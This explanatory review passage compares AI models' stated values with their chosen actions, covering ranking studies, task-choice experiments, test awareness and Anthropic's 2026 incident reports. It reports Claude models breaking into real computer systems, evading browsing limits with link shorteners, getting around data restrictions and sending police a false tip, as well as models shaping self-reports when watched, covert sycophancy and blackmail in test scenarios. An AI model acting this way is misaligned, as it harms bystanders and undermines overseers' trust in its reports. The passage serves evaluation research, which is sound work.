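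The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Each model compared the values in pairs to produce a stated ranking, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against one another to produce a revealed ranking. The researchers also varied whether the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

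The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For 16 values without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − Σ*d*² / 680,

where *d* is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. With forced choices throughout, Llama-3.1-405B had a *ρ* of about 0.2. When it could give neutral answers about its stated values, *ρ* rose to about 0.7. By the formula, the typical difference (the square root of the average *d*²) fell from 5.8 places to 3.6, although the choices in the dilemmas were still forced.

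| Neutral answers allowed in | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation of that agreement with capability, 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| neither | varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| statements only | higher for most models | 0.58 |
| statements and choices | near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between creativity and adaptability. If it is forced to choose, its arbitrary answer about the second pair counts as much as its firm answer about the first. Allowing neutral answers removes this noise from the stated ranking. The method also affects whether more capable models appear to act more in line with their stated values. The relationship is clear only when models can give neutral answers about their values but must choose when their actions are tested.

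When the models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and a few almost always. The researchers had to rank the values from the few decisive choices left, so a correlation near zero may only mean that there was too little data. Mahajan and colleagues interpret the neutral answers as a sign that many models have no clear order of values in concrete situations. If so, a study that forces a choice measures a preference that the model may not have.

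Forcing an action is easier to defend than forcing a statement. A model can answer that the importance of privacy depends on the circumstances, but an agent with somebody's private file open must either send it or not, and waiting has consequences too. A fair list of actions should still include asking the user if the agent could do that in practice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that forced choices can be stable. Most of the models they tested often hedged unless instructed to commit, but when they were, a model's repeated replies agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time on average, even in scenarios that divided people evenly. The choices weren't random, but a repeatable choice can still depend on a small feature of the wording.

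Gu, Wang and Han asked about principles and choices in separate conversations because a model that has just stated a principle tends to adjust its later choices to match it. Asking about both in one conversation would therefore show a smaller gap between them. However, reminding models of their values doesn't reliably close the gap. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, agreement between the ranking and the choices fell for many models, including all those in the Claude family.

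The criticism shows that the size of the gap between stated and chosen values depends on both the model and the method, so figures from studies with different rules can't be used to rank the models. It doesn't show that stated and chosen values agree, because even at a *ρ* of 0.7, a typical value's position differs by several places between the two rankings.

### When a choice is more than another statement

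Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the car dilemma doesn't reveal a preference, because the model has no reason to think it is driving a car. Its choice is then a statement about an imaginary situation, much like the principle it endorsed. By this standard, Shen and colleagues also compared two kinds of statement, since their models picked descriptions of actions that nobody carried out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raised a similar objection to questionnaires about safety.

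The scenarios differ in whether the model's reply carries out the choice. Answering "swerve" does not steer a car, but advising someone to book a trip is itself an action, and a real user could receive the same words. The advice scenarios are therefore closer to how models behave in use, even though the users are invented.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues required 20 models to do the task they picked, so that each choice had a consequence. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 Roman numerals. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in the last, which of two professional assignments to begin. The researchers cut the assignments off after 300 tokens (words or word fragments), without telling the models beforehand.

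When the amount of text was the same, the models chose the shorter version more often for repetitive tasks than for creative ones such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The researchers express this as a difference of −310 on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. The chance of choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one from the comparison group is

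1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) = 0.14.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call these results tedium aversion and covert sycophancy. The choices are good evidence of stable dispositions, but weaker evidence that those names are accurate. All the repetitive tasks have right and wrong answers, while the creative ones don't. A model could choose a shorter list to avoid the extra errors a longer one might bring, whether or not it is averse to repetition. Adding a creative task with checkable answers, or a repetitive one without them, would help separate error avoidance from tedium aversion.

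Some models were also strongly influenced by the order of the options. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose it about 76 percent of the time or more when the options were equally attractive. The researchers corrected their preference scores for this bias, but it shows that a model doesn't necessarily base its choice on the consequences, even when the choice has them.

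The study also doesn't show that choices predict behaviour better than self-reports, because the researchers didn't ask the same models which of these tasks they preferred in the abstract. To test the whole argument, researchers would need to record what each model says, what it chooses in a scenario, and what it does in ordinary use, then check whether the self-report or the scenario choice is closer to ordinary use. AgentHabit includes self-reports and observed work in everyday tasks, but no choices from hypothetical scenarios.

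### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may choose what it expects the testers to approve of, much as people often behave better when they know someone is watching. Its actions are then a form of self-presentation, just as its answers can be. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues think this is a smaller problem for their experiments, because it's hard to tell which of two harmless tasks would impress a tester. Their reply is convincing for tasks involving Roman numerals, but less so for a scenario that tempts a model to do something plainly wrong.

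Improvement on a well-known test is hard to interpret. Anthropic, which develops Claude, found leading models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios about blackmail and corporate espionage. It has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The models' dispositions may have improved, or newer models may recognise that kind of story. New scenarios that offer the same temptation but don't look like tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

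Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that nothing around it was real. In July, Anthropic had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

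The change of mind came partly from an experiment in which the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record after adding signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If its stated belief had made the attack seem acceptable, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks sooner. The results better fit a model that will accept a considerable risk of real harm to finish its task, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

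Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm afterwards if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the reply. This is direct evidence that its self-reports partly served to shape how it appeared to others, though Anthropic describes those answers as inconsistent in general.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these figures to the real world. A model may do harm because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it expects a grade, and neither result shows whether it would hurt real people.

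A single run can also give a misleading picture of a model's values. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. When the researchers reran the model from earlier in the record, it carried on attacking in most of the runs, so they describe the original outcome as possibly lucky.

### The cost of making actions real

A tester can remove doubts about whether a situation is real by letting the model act in the real world, but its actions then affect other people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions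 that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes tests in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

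Claude used one form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, but a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic informed the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

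Testing models in a closed copy of the web protects bystanders, but it brings back the problem of models recognizing tests, because the copy may contain signs that it isn't the real web. Even when an action has real consequences, it doesn't settle what the model values. A model that sends the police a false tip through a real website may not care about wasting their time, or it may think the website is part of an exercise.

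Testers can give some choices real consequences without putting anyone else at risk, for example by making the model do the task it picked. For riskier choices, they can replay a record from ordinary use up to the decisive moment and ask the model for its next action without carrying it out. Changing one fact in the record, such as whether a system's owner has given permission, shows whether the choice depends on that fact. When Anthropic replayed the record of Claude Opus 4.7's incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. Such a replay covers only one step at a time, so it can't show whether the model would have reached the same moment by itself.
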